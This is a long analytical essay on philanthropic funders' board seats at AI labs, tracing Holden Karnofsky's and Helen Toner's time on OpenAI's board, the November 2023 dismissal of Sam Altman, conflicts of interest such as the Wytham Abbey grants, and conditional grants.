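In December 2018, Altman mentioned a plan to move OpenAI's computing to Microsoft in an email to Musk. In March 2019 he asked for Musk's advice on a possible multibillion-dollar investment, and in April he texted him to discuss Microsoft's investment. By then Musk had been off the board for more than a year, so he had no vote, but he could still comment before the deal was done. Microsoft invested $1 billion later that year, in a deal that also supplied OpenAI with computing power.

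The public record does not show what Karnofsky knew or thought about the deal, or about OpenAI's decision in September 2020 to give Microsoft an exclusive license to GPT-3, then its most powerful language model. Altman defended the license to Musk as the least compromising way to get the billions that OpenAI needed. In both cases, the obvious question for a director who cared about governance was how the lab would refuse a partner it could not operate without, but nobody has said that Karnofsky asked it.

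Open Philanthropy's three years of funding should have run out in about March 2020, and Karnofsky kept the seat until 2021, roughly a year longer. This is only modest evidence that a seat can outlast its grant, because the same person still held it and he was not in any known conflict with management. Open Philanthropy had planned informal reviews every year and a deeper one at the end of the grant, but does not appear to have published any of them.

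### The defense, and the evidence that would test it

Defenders of the grant say Karnofsky kept safety and governance on the agenda and encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. According to a secondhand report, the seat also led to good changes that confidentiality agreements prevent anyone from describing. In the interview with Patel, Karnofsky said it had been valuable to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. He also thought OpenAI probably took the risks of AI more seriously than whichever company would otherwise have been in its place.

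These defenses are all plausible. By 2019 OpenAI had organized its roughly 100 staff into three main areas, two of which were safety and policy, which is close to what Karnofsky had planned to argue for. But a board can discuss a subject for years without changing what management does, and none of the defenses includes an example of a release, budget or appointment that would have gone differently without him.

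Karnofsky thinks a good director goes along with management until a crisis, and such a director would also leave few traces. His 2022 essay quotes with approval a similar view from Reid Hoffman, who served with him at OpenAI. When directors are happy with the chief executive, Hoffman said, the chief executive makes the decisions and the board only advises. Karnofsky warns readers not to take the essay as a description of any one organization, but if he followed his own advice at OpenAI, the minutes will show him routinely approving proposals.

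The published emails are also lopsided. They became public mainly because Musk sued, so most are messages he sent or received. Karnofsky's near absence from them shows that he seldom wrote to Musk, but we can learn very little from it about what he said to Altman.

Board minutes would help with the simpler questions, since they normally record who attended, what the board approved, and whether anyone dissented or stayed out of a vote. They are less likely to show who persuaded whom. Successive drafts of the charter and the 2018 term sheet, along with Karnofsky's comments on them, would be the most useful documents for that. If a safeguard first appeared right after he asked for it, the case for the seat would be much stronger.

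Testimony can reveal what the minutes left out. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports testimony by Helen Toner, who joined the board after Karnofsky left. Nobody had brought the launch to the board, so the minutes could hardly have recorded a discussion of it. Similar testimony about Karnofsky's years could establish whether the directors saw Microsoft's terms before Altman had settled them. Altman and Brockman could also say whether Karnofsky ever talked them out of anything, though both have reasons to make OpenAI's early governance look good. Open Philanthropy's annual reviews of the seat, if it wrote them down, might be more reliable, since its staff would have judged the seat before anyone knew the outcome.

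## OpenAI, 2021 to 2023: a new director, a vote and the loss of the seats

Holden Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021 without a public quarrel. Helen Toner, who had worked under him at Open Philanthropy, joined it that September. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he returned to the job within a week. LittleSis, a database of influential people and organizations, dates the end of Toner's term to November 29, 13 days after she signed the dismissal.

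### Was it still a funder's seat?

Toner had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy. She then studied the Chinese AI industry in Beijing before joining the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank that Open Philanthropy also funded. When OpenAI (2021) announced her appointment, it mentioned her former job at Open Philanthropy and quoted praise from Altman and from Greg Brockman, then the board's chairman. It did not say who had proposed her.

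Commentators have guessed that Karnofsky recommended Toner, which the timing makes plausible. But a recommendation is much weaker than a right to nominate, and there is no public evidence that Open Philanthropy had such a right. Any promise of a seat in the grant agreement had probably expired when the money ran out in 2020. There is also no public evidence that Toner took instructions from Open Philanthropy, her former employer.

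The board may have wanted Toner for other reasons, such as her expertise in policy. Four months earlier it had appointed Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, and OpenAI (2021) explained that its goal required expertise in public policy as well as technology.

Her seat was therefore a funder's seat only loosely, and only if Karnofsky did put her name forward. Her appointment still counts a little against the prediction that a funder without a nomination right loses its seat when its director leaves, because OpenAI's board chose someone who shared much of Open Philanthropy's outlook even though OpenAI no longer depended on the funder's money.

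### From nine directors to six

The board had eight members in 2019. Toner later replaced Karnofsky, and Hurd's arrival brought the total to nine. Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis left in early 2023, Hurd left that summer to run for president, and the board did not replace any of the three.

| Date | Executives on the board | Outside directors | Total | Votes needed if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
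| January 2023 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever | D'Angelo, Hoffman, Hurd, McCauley, Toner, Zilis | 9 | 5 |
| April 2023 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever | D'Angelo, Hurd, McCauley, Toner | 7 | 4 |
| November 16, 2023 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever | D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner | 6 | 4 |
| After the dismissal | Sutskever | D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner | 4 | 3 |
| End of November 2023 | None | D'Angelo, Summers, Taylor | 3 | 2 |

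Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman. In January they would have needed a fifth vote, and it is hard to see who would have cast it. Altman thought Hoffman was "generally a good board member" and credited him with rescuing OpenAI at a desperate moment. Zilis had complaints about Altman but sent him a kind message when he lost his job. Hurd's view is harder to guess.

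In sworn pretrial testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He said it had not been feasible until several directors left and the board's majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

The vacancies stayed open because the remaining directors could not agree on candidates. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) reproduces parts of Toner's and McCauley's depositions. The board considered four AI safety researchers: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at Open Philanthropy. Toner testified that Altman stalled and helped cause a deadlock, and that he generally proposed people with a background in commercial startups. Christiano did not join the board of OpenAI's nonprofit until September 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*,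 2026).

By the autumn the board had three executives and three outsiders, so a single appointment could have decided who controlled it. A safety researcher who voted with the outsiders would have given them four votes out of seven without Sutskever's, and an ally of Altman would have given the executives the same majority. Each side therefore had a good reason to block the other's candidates, whatever it thought of them as individuals.

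Altman had already tried to remove one of the outsiders. In April 2023 he emailed the board to suggest that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large, because D'Angelo's company, Quora, had a product that used language models from OpenAI and its competitors. Toner replied that the board had agreed on a different test, which excluded people closely involved with companies that trained their own rival models. Brockman then offered another reason for removing D'Angelo. By Toner's account, she persuaded Altman on the phone to discuss the problem with D'Angelo first, and the matter was dropped.

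This is a better example of a director's influence than anything known from Karnofsky's time. If Toner had said nothing, D'Angelo might have left, and seven months later he cast one of the four votes to remove Altman. Toner acted by email and telephone, without a board vote. The outside directors had another small success when Altman proposed giving several hundred thousand dollars to Hurd's campaign while still expecting Hurd to return to the board. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo objected, and Altman dropped the idea. Both stories come from Toner, who had good reason to remember them favorably, and both concern the board's independence rather than the safety of any product.

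### What the directors could see

The main argument for a seat is that directors learn of decisions before outsiders do, but at OpenAI they sometimes didn't. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026), Toner learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. Zilis, then still a director, testified that the entire board expressed "extreme concern" at hearing nothing in advance.

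The directors also learned by chance about Altman's role in OpenAI's startup fund, which invests in other companies. People at a dinner asked D'Angelo how the fund worked. He emailed the board to find out, and the directors learned from the replies that Altman owned it. Altman was supposed to be a director with no financial interest in OpenAI, so they thought he should have told them.

OpenAI's own executives could have told the board much more. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a document from September 2022, more than a year before the dismissal, in which Murati, the chief technology officer, complained to Altman about chaos, constant panic and shifting priorities. Sutskever's doubts went back about as far. But he testified that he did not often talk to Toner or McCauley in 2023, and that he saw McCauley at OpenAI's offices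 about as often as there were board meetings.

Karnofsky had planned to visit about once a week. A director who kept to that schedule might have heard these complaints while the board still had time to look into them properly. But the executives would have needed to trust that director, and Sutskever evidently waited until he thought speaking up could achieve something.

### The case against Altman

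Toner testified that Altman's dismissal began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns. She described "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause", involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

Sutskever talked to the three outside directors, who asked him for evidence. He sent them, by disappearing email, a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

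McCauley agreed under questioning that six incidents had contributed to the decision. Three of them involved the joint safety board, a body that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review new models before release:

- Altman delayed the appointment of a safety expert to the board of directors.
- He told directors that the joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, when it had not approved them all.
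- He did not tell them that a test of GPT-4 in India had gone ahead without the joint safety board's review.
- He did not tell them about ChatGPT before its release.
- He misreported what McCauley had said about Toner.
- He said the legal department had told him that GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, did not need the joint safety board's review.

These are the directors' allegations, and Altman rejected the general charge. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the court.

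The incident involving McCauley and Toner grew out of a research paper that Toner co-wrote and her think tank published in October 2023. The paper criticized OpenAI's approach to safety, at least by implication. Sutskever remembered it as praising Anthropic, and thought it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director to publish. At one point he supported asking her to leave.

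Field and Lopatto (2026) report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* that Altman then told Sutskever that another director, McCauley, thought Toner should resign. McCauley denied ever having said it. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, an article on the trial, calls Altman's statement a lie.

Toner's departure would have left three executives and two outsiders on the board, so the executives could have filled the empty seats without any outsider's consent. Altman may have thought only that a director shouldn't criticize the company in print, and Sutskever agreed with him on that. But the outsiders were bound to notice how her departure would shift the board, especially after the attempt to remove D'Angelo. The episode also shows funders a drawback of choosing a working researcher as a director, since an independent publication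 can give management a respectable reason to want that person out.

### Five days in November

On November 16 the four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They announced the changes the next day, saying only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company.

With all six directors voting, a switch by any one of the four would have tied the vote and left Altman in his job. Toner's vote was decisive in that sense, and nobody has shown that any of Karnofsky's votes was. An ally of Altman in her seat could also have warned him beforehand. It is less clear that the vote depended on her link to Open Philanthropy. D'Angelo, a technology executive with no such background, had seen the same evidence and voted the same way, so another independent-minded outsider might have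 too.

The directors lost control of events almost immediately. At a meeting after they dismissed Altman, the executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed unless he returned, and that its destruction would be contrary to its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but was sure they did not apply.

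Over the weekend the board also discussed a merger with Anthropic, under which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Toner testified that she thought it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". Sutskever remembered her as the director most supportive of the merger and the others as fairly supportive. Toner replied publicly that she had not arranged the call with Anthropic and that Sutskever was wrong about the other directors, as quoted by Marketing AI Institute. The talks ended quickly.

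On Sunday the directors issued a statement standing by their decision and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. By then Murati was trying to bring Altman back. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and everyone else at OpenAI. More than 750 employees, almost the whole staff, signed a letter threatening to take the Microsoft jobs. Murati's name came first, and by Monday morning Sutskever had signed too.

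The staff also had a lot of money at stake. The dismissal put in doubt a pending sale of employees' shares that would have valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. As Microsoft discussed hiring the team, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, estimated that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares. The $25 billion averages about $33 million for each of 750 people, though the real holdings must have been very unequal. If Microsoft had paid close to that amount, employees could have left OpenAI and kept most of the value of their shares.

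Sutskever's behavior does not fit well with the theory that money decided everything. He had about $4 billion in vested shares and may have been OpenAI's largest individual shareholder, yet he voted to dismiss Altman, which is hard to explain as an attempt to protect his stake. He testified that he was not worried about his equity that weekend and that he changed sides because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed. His lawyers would not let him say what his stake was worth, and he believed OpenAI was probably paying them.

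Five days after the announcement, the directors agreed to reinstate Altman. Fortune (2023) reports that Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chairman of a new board whose other members were the economist Lawrence Summers and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

### How far was the vote about safety?

At the time, many people assumed that the directors wanted to slow AI down. Vinod Khosla, an early investor, blamed their "religion of 'effective altruism'", a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has many members worried about AI. After she resigned, Toner denied this, writing that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company and that the directors were "not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work".

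The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed Altman's dismissal for the new board. According to a summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

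OpenAI did not publish the full report, and Zilis told the court that this worried her more than anything else about the affair. Two directors, Taylor and Summers, oversaw the review. McCauley doubted Taylor's independence because Altman had earlier proposed him as a director and the two had known each other for a long time. Sutskever had no reason to question either man's independence. The summary agrees with Toner on the main point, although she and the new board had little reason to protect each other.

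Yet three of McCauley's six incidents concern safety reviews, and a fourth concerns a safety expert for the board. Safety explains why the directors cared so much about accurate information, but their ground for dismissing Altman was that he did not provide it. Their claim about GPT-4 Turbo was that they could not believe what he told them about how OpenAI had checked it, not that it was dangerous. Toner even thought the joint safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

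Some of the safety evidence was also weak. Sutskever based his account of the GPT-4 Turbo incident on what Murati had told him. He later testified that he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had opposed a review. He had not asked the lawyer whose opinion Altman had allegedly misreported, and it "didn't occur" to him to speak to several other people named in the memo.

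Most of this testimony became public through *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in the spring of 2026. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and that the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The case concerned Musk's donations and OpenAI's change of purpose, so the verdict does not settle whether the directors were right about Altman.

### Could any board have held out?

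Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo could have refused to reinstate Altman, and nobody could have outvoted them. Altman and Brockman were no longer on the board, so the three directors still had three votes out of four after Sutskever changed sides. Their seats still gave them legal power, although a common conclusion from their defeat is that board seats are worthless once a lab's staff and investors line up behind its chief executive.

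The directors could not keep OpenAI's researchers at work, and Microsoft was unusually well placed to hire them. According to a filing by Musk's lawyers, which Heath quotes, the 2023 agreement between the companies gave Microsoft rights to all the technology OpenAI developed before or during its term, except artificial general intelligence. Microsoft also supplied the computing power. Altman's team could therefore have carried on much the same work there, without a nonprofit board above it. A director who cared only about safety might reasonably have thought that outcome worse than taking Altman back.

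This suggests that the directors' more important chance to protect the board's independence came before the November vote to dismiss Altman. If they had a say in the 2023 agreement, they might have asked for terms that made it harder for Microsoft to absorb the staff, such as a promise not to recruit them.

The seats did have some value. Altman needed the directors' agreement to return quickly, and they won modest concessions in exchange. D'Angelo remained on the new board, Altman accepted an outside investigation, and he and Brockman stayed off the board at first, though Altman rejoined it in March 2024. Outside directors could also change the chief executive's mind when neither the staff nor Microsoft had any interest in the question, as they did in the earlier arguments over D'Angelo and the campaign donation.

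### Would better preparation have worked?

Others think the directors had a defensible case but ruined it. There is strong evidence that they prepared badly. They did not consult Microsoft or any other investor, look at Altman's or Brockman's personnel files, or let either man answer the accusations. WilmerHale made similar criticisms in its summary. Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had wrongly expected employees not to feel strongly either way.

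The directors had a reason for secrecy, however. If Sutskever was right about Altman, a proper inquiry would have given Altman time to stop it, perhaps by winning over one of the four directors, and they needed all four votes. But the secrecy also left them without allies when they announced the dismissal.

They could have written a full explanation in advance and published it on the first day without risking a leak. Instead, employees had little more than a phrase about candor to go on, and Toner didn't give her first extensive public account until the following May (Hetzner, 2024). Legal caution may explain some of this silence, but by May her account could no longer affect the outcome.

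The directors could also have secured the support of Murati, on whom their plan depended. She had supplied much of the evidence, knew about the plan to make her interim chief executive, and had the staff's respect. Toner testified that Murati never told her team how much her own concerns had influenced the decision. In Toner's view, Murati held back to find out how the wind was blowing, without realizing that "she was the wind". Murati testified that her complaints were entirely about management and that the board had not followed a process anyone could trust.

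A clear explanation and a committed interim chief executive would probably have slowed the revolt but not stopped it. The directors in the *Demoulas* case prepared carefully and won, but their chief executive did not have one of the world's richest companies offering to hire everyone who followed him. At OpenAI, a better explanation from the board would not have removed that offer or the threat to the share sale.

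### Would a nomination right have saved the seat?

A few defenders of the 2017 grant argue that $30 million was a fair price for a seat on OpenAI's board, and that the mistake was failing to keep it. While OpenAI still needed the money, Open Philanthropy could have asked for a lasting right to fill the seat.

Such a right would have made little difference in 2021, when someone close to the funder joined the board anyway. It would have mattered more in November 2023, because the funder could have named Toner's successor. But Altman's side was already insisting on new directors and could have demanded that Open Philanthropy give up the right too. If the right existed only in the bylaws, the other directors might have been able to delete it. A contract that OpenAI could not change alone would have been safer, but it would still have secured only one vote on a board chosen largely to end the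 dispute.

The argument also omits the three seats that mattered most in 2023, those held by Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd. Open Philanthropy had no claim to any of them. A rule that let an independent body fill vacancies after, say, three months would have broken the deadlock. It could have given the outsiders a secure majority without a secret alliance with Sutskever.

Filling the empty seats could just as easily have prevented Altman's dismissal. Four directors were enough to remove him only because those seats were empty, and two new members who trusted him would have kept him in place. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, sees little chance that the later board will dismiss him again, and thinks its members are pressing the company harder for returns to investors.

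## Conflicts of interest when a funder's representative is a director

Holden Karnofsky gave up his seat on OpenAI's board because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic, a competing lab. His departure shows that a conflict of interest can end a funder's seat without a dispute with management. A conflict can also do harm while the director stays, if it makes the funder too generous to the lab or too quiet about its faults.

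### Working for the funder and the grantee

A funder's employee who joins a grantee's board owes a duty of loyalty to the grantee while still working for the funder. Under the Gates Foundation's *Board Service Policy and Guidelines* (published version last revised in May 2010), the duty to the grantee outweighs the duty to the foundation, even though the foundation sponsors the employee and pays their expenses. The foundation gives the example of a grantee choosing its annual strategy. If one option is better for the grantee's long-term health but another suits the foundation's plans much better, the employee must support the first.

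Confidentiality is harder to manage when the director also handles the funder's grant to the lab. Suppose the director learns at a board meeting that the lab skipped a safety test, and a month later has to recommend whether to renew the grant. Directors generally are not allowed to tell the funder about the skipped test without the lab's consent.

When a grant comes up for renewal, a funder's representative on the board may also have to judge their own work. Open Philanthropy planned to base further funding for OpenAI partly on whether its involvement was making the lab a better force for safety. That involvement was mostly Karnofsky's, and he ran Open Philanthropy. A negative review would have required his staff to tell him that his work on the board had not achieved this. Letts and Ryan similarly worried that a funder on the board would protect its own investment.

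Directors also have reasons not to criticize the lab in public. They share responsibility for its decisions, and they know things they aren't allowed to disclose. When Helen Toner co-wrote a paper that criticized OpenAI, at least one other director wanted her to leave the board.

### The Wytham Abbey grants

Claire Zabel's case is the best-documented example of one person serving both the funder and the recipient of a grant. Zabel ran an Open Philanthropy program that aimed to draw people into work on risks to humanity's long-term future, and she sat on the board of the Effective Ventures Foundation (EVF), a charity that housed several effective altruism projects. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to EVF, totaling £17.3 million, to buy, renovate and run Wytham Abbey, a conference venue near Oxford. Zabel investigated the request on Open Philanthropy's behalf.

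Zabel said she joined the board partly because she expected "synergies" between the two roles, including in her work on EVF's grants. Leaders at both organizations knew about the arrangement, and EVF did not pay her. Critics asked why nobody else at Open Philanthropy could have assessed the request. Her defenders replied that she had nothing to gain personally, and that excluding her would have wasted what she learned on the board.

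The purchase became an embarrassment, and EVF's board later decided to sell the Abbey after consulting its major donors, according to *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey*. But it is hard to blame the grant on Zabel's dual role. By her account, money was plentiful when Open Philanthropy committed the funds in November 2021, and her team was experimenting with approving by default requests that fit its priorities. An assessor with no link to EVF might have approved the grant under the same instructions. Still, the Hewlett Foundation's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2020) defines a conflict as any case where a skeptical viewer might reasonably think self-interest could taint the decision. Zabel's role probably met that test, whether or not it affected her judgment.

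Two other EVF trustees had ties to FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder also funded AI safety work. One was chief executive of FTX's foundation, and the other was an unpaid adviser to its grantmaking fund. After FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened an inquiry into EVF. *Charity Inquiry* (2024) found it unclear whether the two were acting for EVF or for FTX's foundation at any given time. Until October 2022, EVF did not require new trustees to disclose potential conflicts. However, the regulator found no unmanaged conflict over the FTX money and no sign that any trustee had acted against EVF's interests.

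Both trustees recused themselves from decisions about FTX and later resigned. EVF's British board had five members, so their recusal left three, including Zabel, to deal with the crisis. She described the board as "somewhat underwater", and the same events were creating urgent work for her at Open Philanthropy. Recusal works badly when three of five directors have ties to funders.

### Family ties at OpenAI

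When Open Philanthropy announced the OpenAI grant, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy also wrote that its choice of labs to work with rested largely on its technical advisers' views. It did not name the advisers it relied on, and it consulted other labs and safety organizations as well.

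Few people in 2017 understood both AI research and its possible dangers, and many of them knew one another. A funder that refused advice from anyone with a personal tie might have received worse advice. This is a reason to require disclosure and an independent reviewer rather than ban such advice. Some later proposals were stricter about close relationships. *COI policies for grantmakers*, a 2023 post, suggests treating housemates as a moderate conflict and close family or current partners as a high one. *Request for Feedback*, a draft policy for the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants, treats a romantic relationship with a potential grantee as sufficient grounds for recusal.

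The conflict grew after the grant. Both Amodeis became vice presidents of OpenAI while Karnofsky was a director, so he was helping to oversee a lab that his wife and brother-in-law were helping to run. Open Philanthropy had also planned to consider how well it agreed with OpenAI's leadership when it reviewed the grant. Neither organization appears to have explained how it handled the conflict. Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing relationship disclosures in August 2017, citing the privacy of staff and grantees.

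Anthropic's founding made the conflict unmanageable, because a rival lab is relevant to almost everything an AI lab's board discusses, including research plans, product launches and hiring. If Karnofsky had recused himself from all these discussions, he would have had little left to do as a director. Loeber, in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, dates his resignation to the fall of 2021. By early 2025 he was working at Anthropic.

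### Safety funders' shares in Anthropic

Some of the largest donors to AI safety have also invested in Anthropic, among them Dustin Moskovitz, who served as a board observer there. In early 2025, Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved his shares to a nonprofit so that the couple would not profit personally from selling them, according to a New York Times account quoted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

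The transfer removed the couple's personal gain, but the conflict may remain. If the nonprofit funds AI safety work, it can give away more when Anthropic's share price rises, and that money could go to groups whose job is to criticize Anthropic. Outsiders cannot check this without knowing which nonprofit holds the shares.

Jaan Tallinn, another early investor, has described his approach as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. One defense is that other investors would have supplied the money anyway and kept the profits. Critics reply that investing endorses the company and may make it awkward for the investor to criticize it later.

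When Anthropic went public in November 2026, Moskovitz said that it and every other leading lab should "slow down and stop racing". But he no longer stood to gain from the shares, and an observer has no duty of loyalty to the company, so his example is weak evidence that a sitting director with a large stake would be as frank.

A safety funder's stake can also end up with owners it did not choose. According to Fortune (2025), FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic, and its stake sold for $884 million in 2024 to repay FTX's customers. That obligation gave the sellers a reason to seek a good price rather than a buyer who cared about safety.

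These conflicts will probably grow. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's stock market debut valued it at $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, which would leave them with $28 billion, or an average of $4 billion each. Karnofsky has acknowledged a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic through his wife. He has also said that selling her shares would not make him impartial, because he would still be married to Anthropic's president, and that the shares carry voting rights that matter for the company's governance.

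Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that valuation, into a new public benefit fund. If much of the money for AI safety comes from Anthropic shares, a funder that seeks a seat on OpenAI's board may be a major shareholder in OpenAI's rival, or depend on people who are, and OpenAI could reasonably refuse the request. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust avoids financial conflicts of interest by choosing trustees who have no financial stake.

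### Who can waive a conflict?

An organization can often accept a conflict that puts only its own interests at risk. The person who decides must know the facts and not share the conflict. The table gives a rough guide to who that might be.

| Conflict | Who can consent |
|---|---|
| A funder's employee joins the grantee's board | Both organizations |
| The same employee assesses the grantee's next grant | The funder, preferably with its donors' knowledge |
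| The director gives the funder confidential information | The grantee |
| The director's spouse runs a competing lab | The grantee's other directors |
| A private foundation makes a prohibited deal with its donor | Nobody |

The last row reflects the US tax rules on self-dealing. A private foundation typically gets its money from one person, family or company. Section 4941 of the tax code penalizes most deals between such a foundation and its "disqualified persons". These are mainly its large donors, its managers, their close relatives, and companies in which they hold more than 35% of the votes. The law covers sales, loans and leases, and other uses of the foundation's money for these people's benefit, though the foundation can pay them reasonably for certain services. Even if the price was fair, the person who benefits owes a tax of 10% of the amount involved for each year, and 200% if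 they fail to undo the deal. The Mellon Foundation's *Conflicts of Interest and Disclosure Policy* requires the foundation to send the policy to all its disqualified persons every year.

These rules do not normally stop a foundation from funding a charity that has one of the foundation's managers on its board, because other charities do not count as disqualified persons. OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit when it received the 2017 grant. A foundation would need to be much more careful about funding a for-profit lab in which its donor held shares, since the grant might benefit the donor. The rules may not cover staff at a separate organization that only recommends grants, so that organization's own policy matters more.

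### The private equity comparison

Members of the Effective Altruism Forum debated funders' board seats in May 2023. In *It is good for EA funders to have seats on boards*, Young (2023) argued that the practice is normal, especially in the United States. Young also argued that a seat lets funders ask questions when they matter, instead of at a later funding meeting, and may let them attach fewer conditions to their money.

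Good evidence supports Young's claim that the practice is normal. NCFP's *Serving as a Grantmaker Representative on a Grantee Board*, a guide for family foundations, notes that some grantmakers require a seat as a condition of funding. The Gates Foundation lists the Global Fund and GAVI, two large international health organizations, among those whose boards its employees have joined. But the normal practice is less risky than Zabel's arrangement. The Gates Foundation does not let the employee who manages a grant join the grantee's board unless its chief executive approves, which generally happens only for organizations the foundation is setting up. One participant in the debate made a similar distinction, accepting funders on boards but not the person who decides on the grants.

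Another participant, Larks, defended dual roles by pointing to private equity funds, which buy companies with their investors' money. Employees of these funds routinely sit on the companies' boards, so they have duties both to the fund's investors and to each company's other owners. Jason, who had raised several concerns about conflicts, thought this was a good analogy but saw two differences. Private equity investors are usually sophisticated and want the fund to have a seat, so they have in effect consented to the dual role. Everyone involved also wants to make money, which they can count, whereas charities and donors have no common measure of the good they do.

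The point about consent is weaker when a funder has only a few major donors. Jason thought that the ultimate donor could waive Zabel's conflict, but that a charity funded by the public could not practically ask all its donors. Good Ventures, the donors' own foundation, described Karnofsky's OpenAI board seat on its website, so the donors evidently knew about it. It is less clear how much they knew about his other ties when they agreed.

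The difficulty of comparing aims is more serious for an AI lab than for most charities. Suppose a funder wants to delay a model by six months for more testing, while the lab believes a delay would let a less careful competitor get ahead. Both may want to reduce the danger, and financial accounts cannot settle who is right. A director employed by the funder could easily mistake the funder's view for the lab's interest. Private equity has its own disputes, such as the one alleged in *Zync v. Porsche*, but a court can at least examine what a refusal to raise money cost the company.

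### What each remedy costs in influence

A director loses little influence through recusal when a conflict is narrow. If a lab's board makes 40 decisions a year and one concerns the funder's grant, a director recused from that decision still votes on the other 39. But if the director's spouse runs a rival lab, the director might have to be recused from 30 of the 40, and the remaining ten are unlikely to be the important ones.

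The funder can also have one employee serve as director and another manage the grant. The director can then still vote at the lab, but the funder has to decide on renewal without its best-informed employee. The lab also has less reason to please a director who has no say over its next payment, but its managers may be more honest with that director.

An independent nominee avoids more of the conflict. The Gates Foundation suggests that an outside expert could take the seat on its behalf. Such a person has no job at the funder to protect and no grant to defend. The funder loses some of its ability to guide the director and learn what the board is discussing, but the director keeps a full vote. If the funder mainly wants the lab to make safer decisions, this is probably the best trade-off. Toner was in roughly this position at OpenAI, and she was one of the four directors who voted to dismiss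 Altman. An observer would have had even fewer conflicts, but no vote.

A cap on funder-linked seats protects the grantee's independence more than it helps a funder-linked director, who still has loyalties to both organizations. Jason thought one such seat out of five was close to neutral, and that the same seat on a smaller board would probably do more harm than good. The cap denies the funder the large gain in voting power that a second seat on a board of five can bring. Enlarging the board to make room for that seat adds little voting power. If the other directors vote independently, two seats out of ten give a Shapley-Shubik index of 2/9, barely more than the 1/5 for one seat out of five.

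The Gates Foundation also does not let its representatives form a majority or hold a veto, partly for tax reasons. US private foundations must pay out a minimum amount each year, and a grant to an organization that the foundation controls may not count toward that minimum. This makes it harder for a foundation to get the kinds of power that would matter most in a conflict with management.

Foundations' own policies may also limit how long they keep a board seat. The Gates Foundation will not sponsor employees on the boards of for-profit companies, which would rule out Anthropic's board. It reviews its other seats every year and considers, among other things, whether the grant has ended. A foundation that uses board service to supervise a grant is likely to leave when the grant ends, even if the lab would let it stay.

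Karnofsky's former organization, Coefficient Giving, has also become more cautious. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy* generally discourages staff from joining grantees' boards and encourages them to serve as observers or give detailed feedback instead. The policy allows exceptions, so a staff member could still take a seat like Karnofsky's in 2017, but would have to justify it first.

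## Conditional and staged grants

A funder that takes no seat on a lab's board can still attach terms to its money. Under a conditional grant, the lab receives or keeps the money only if it meets stated conditions. Under a staged grant, the funder pays in installments and may withhold any of them. A condition usually has no force unless the grant is staged, because a funder that has already paid in full can only ask for a refund.

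### How a condition works

Suppose a funder promises a lab $10 million every January for three years, provided that an outside group tests each new model before release. The funder and the lab must first agree on who decides whether the lab has complied. The lab could certify this itself, but that would not settle a dispute. The funder's staff could check, though they may be reluctant to report that a grant they recommended has gone wrong. An independent evaluator is more credible but costs more and needs access that only the lab can give.

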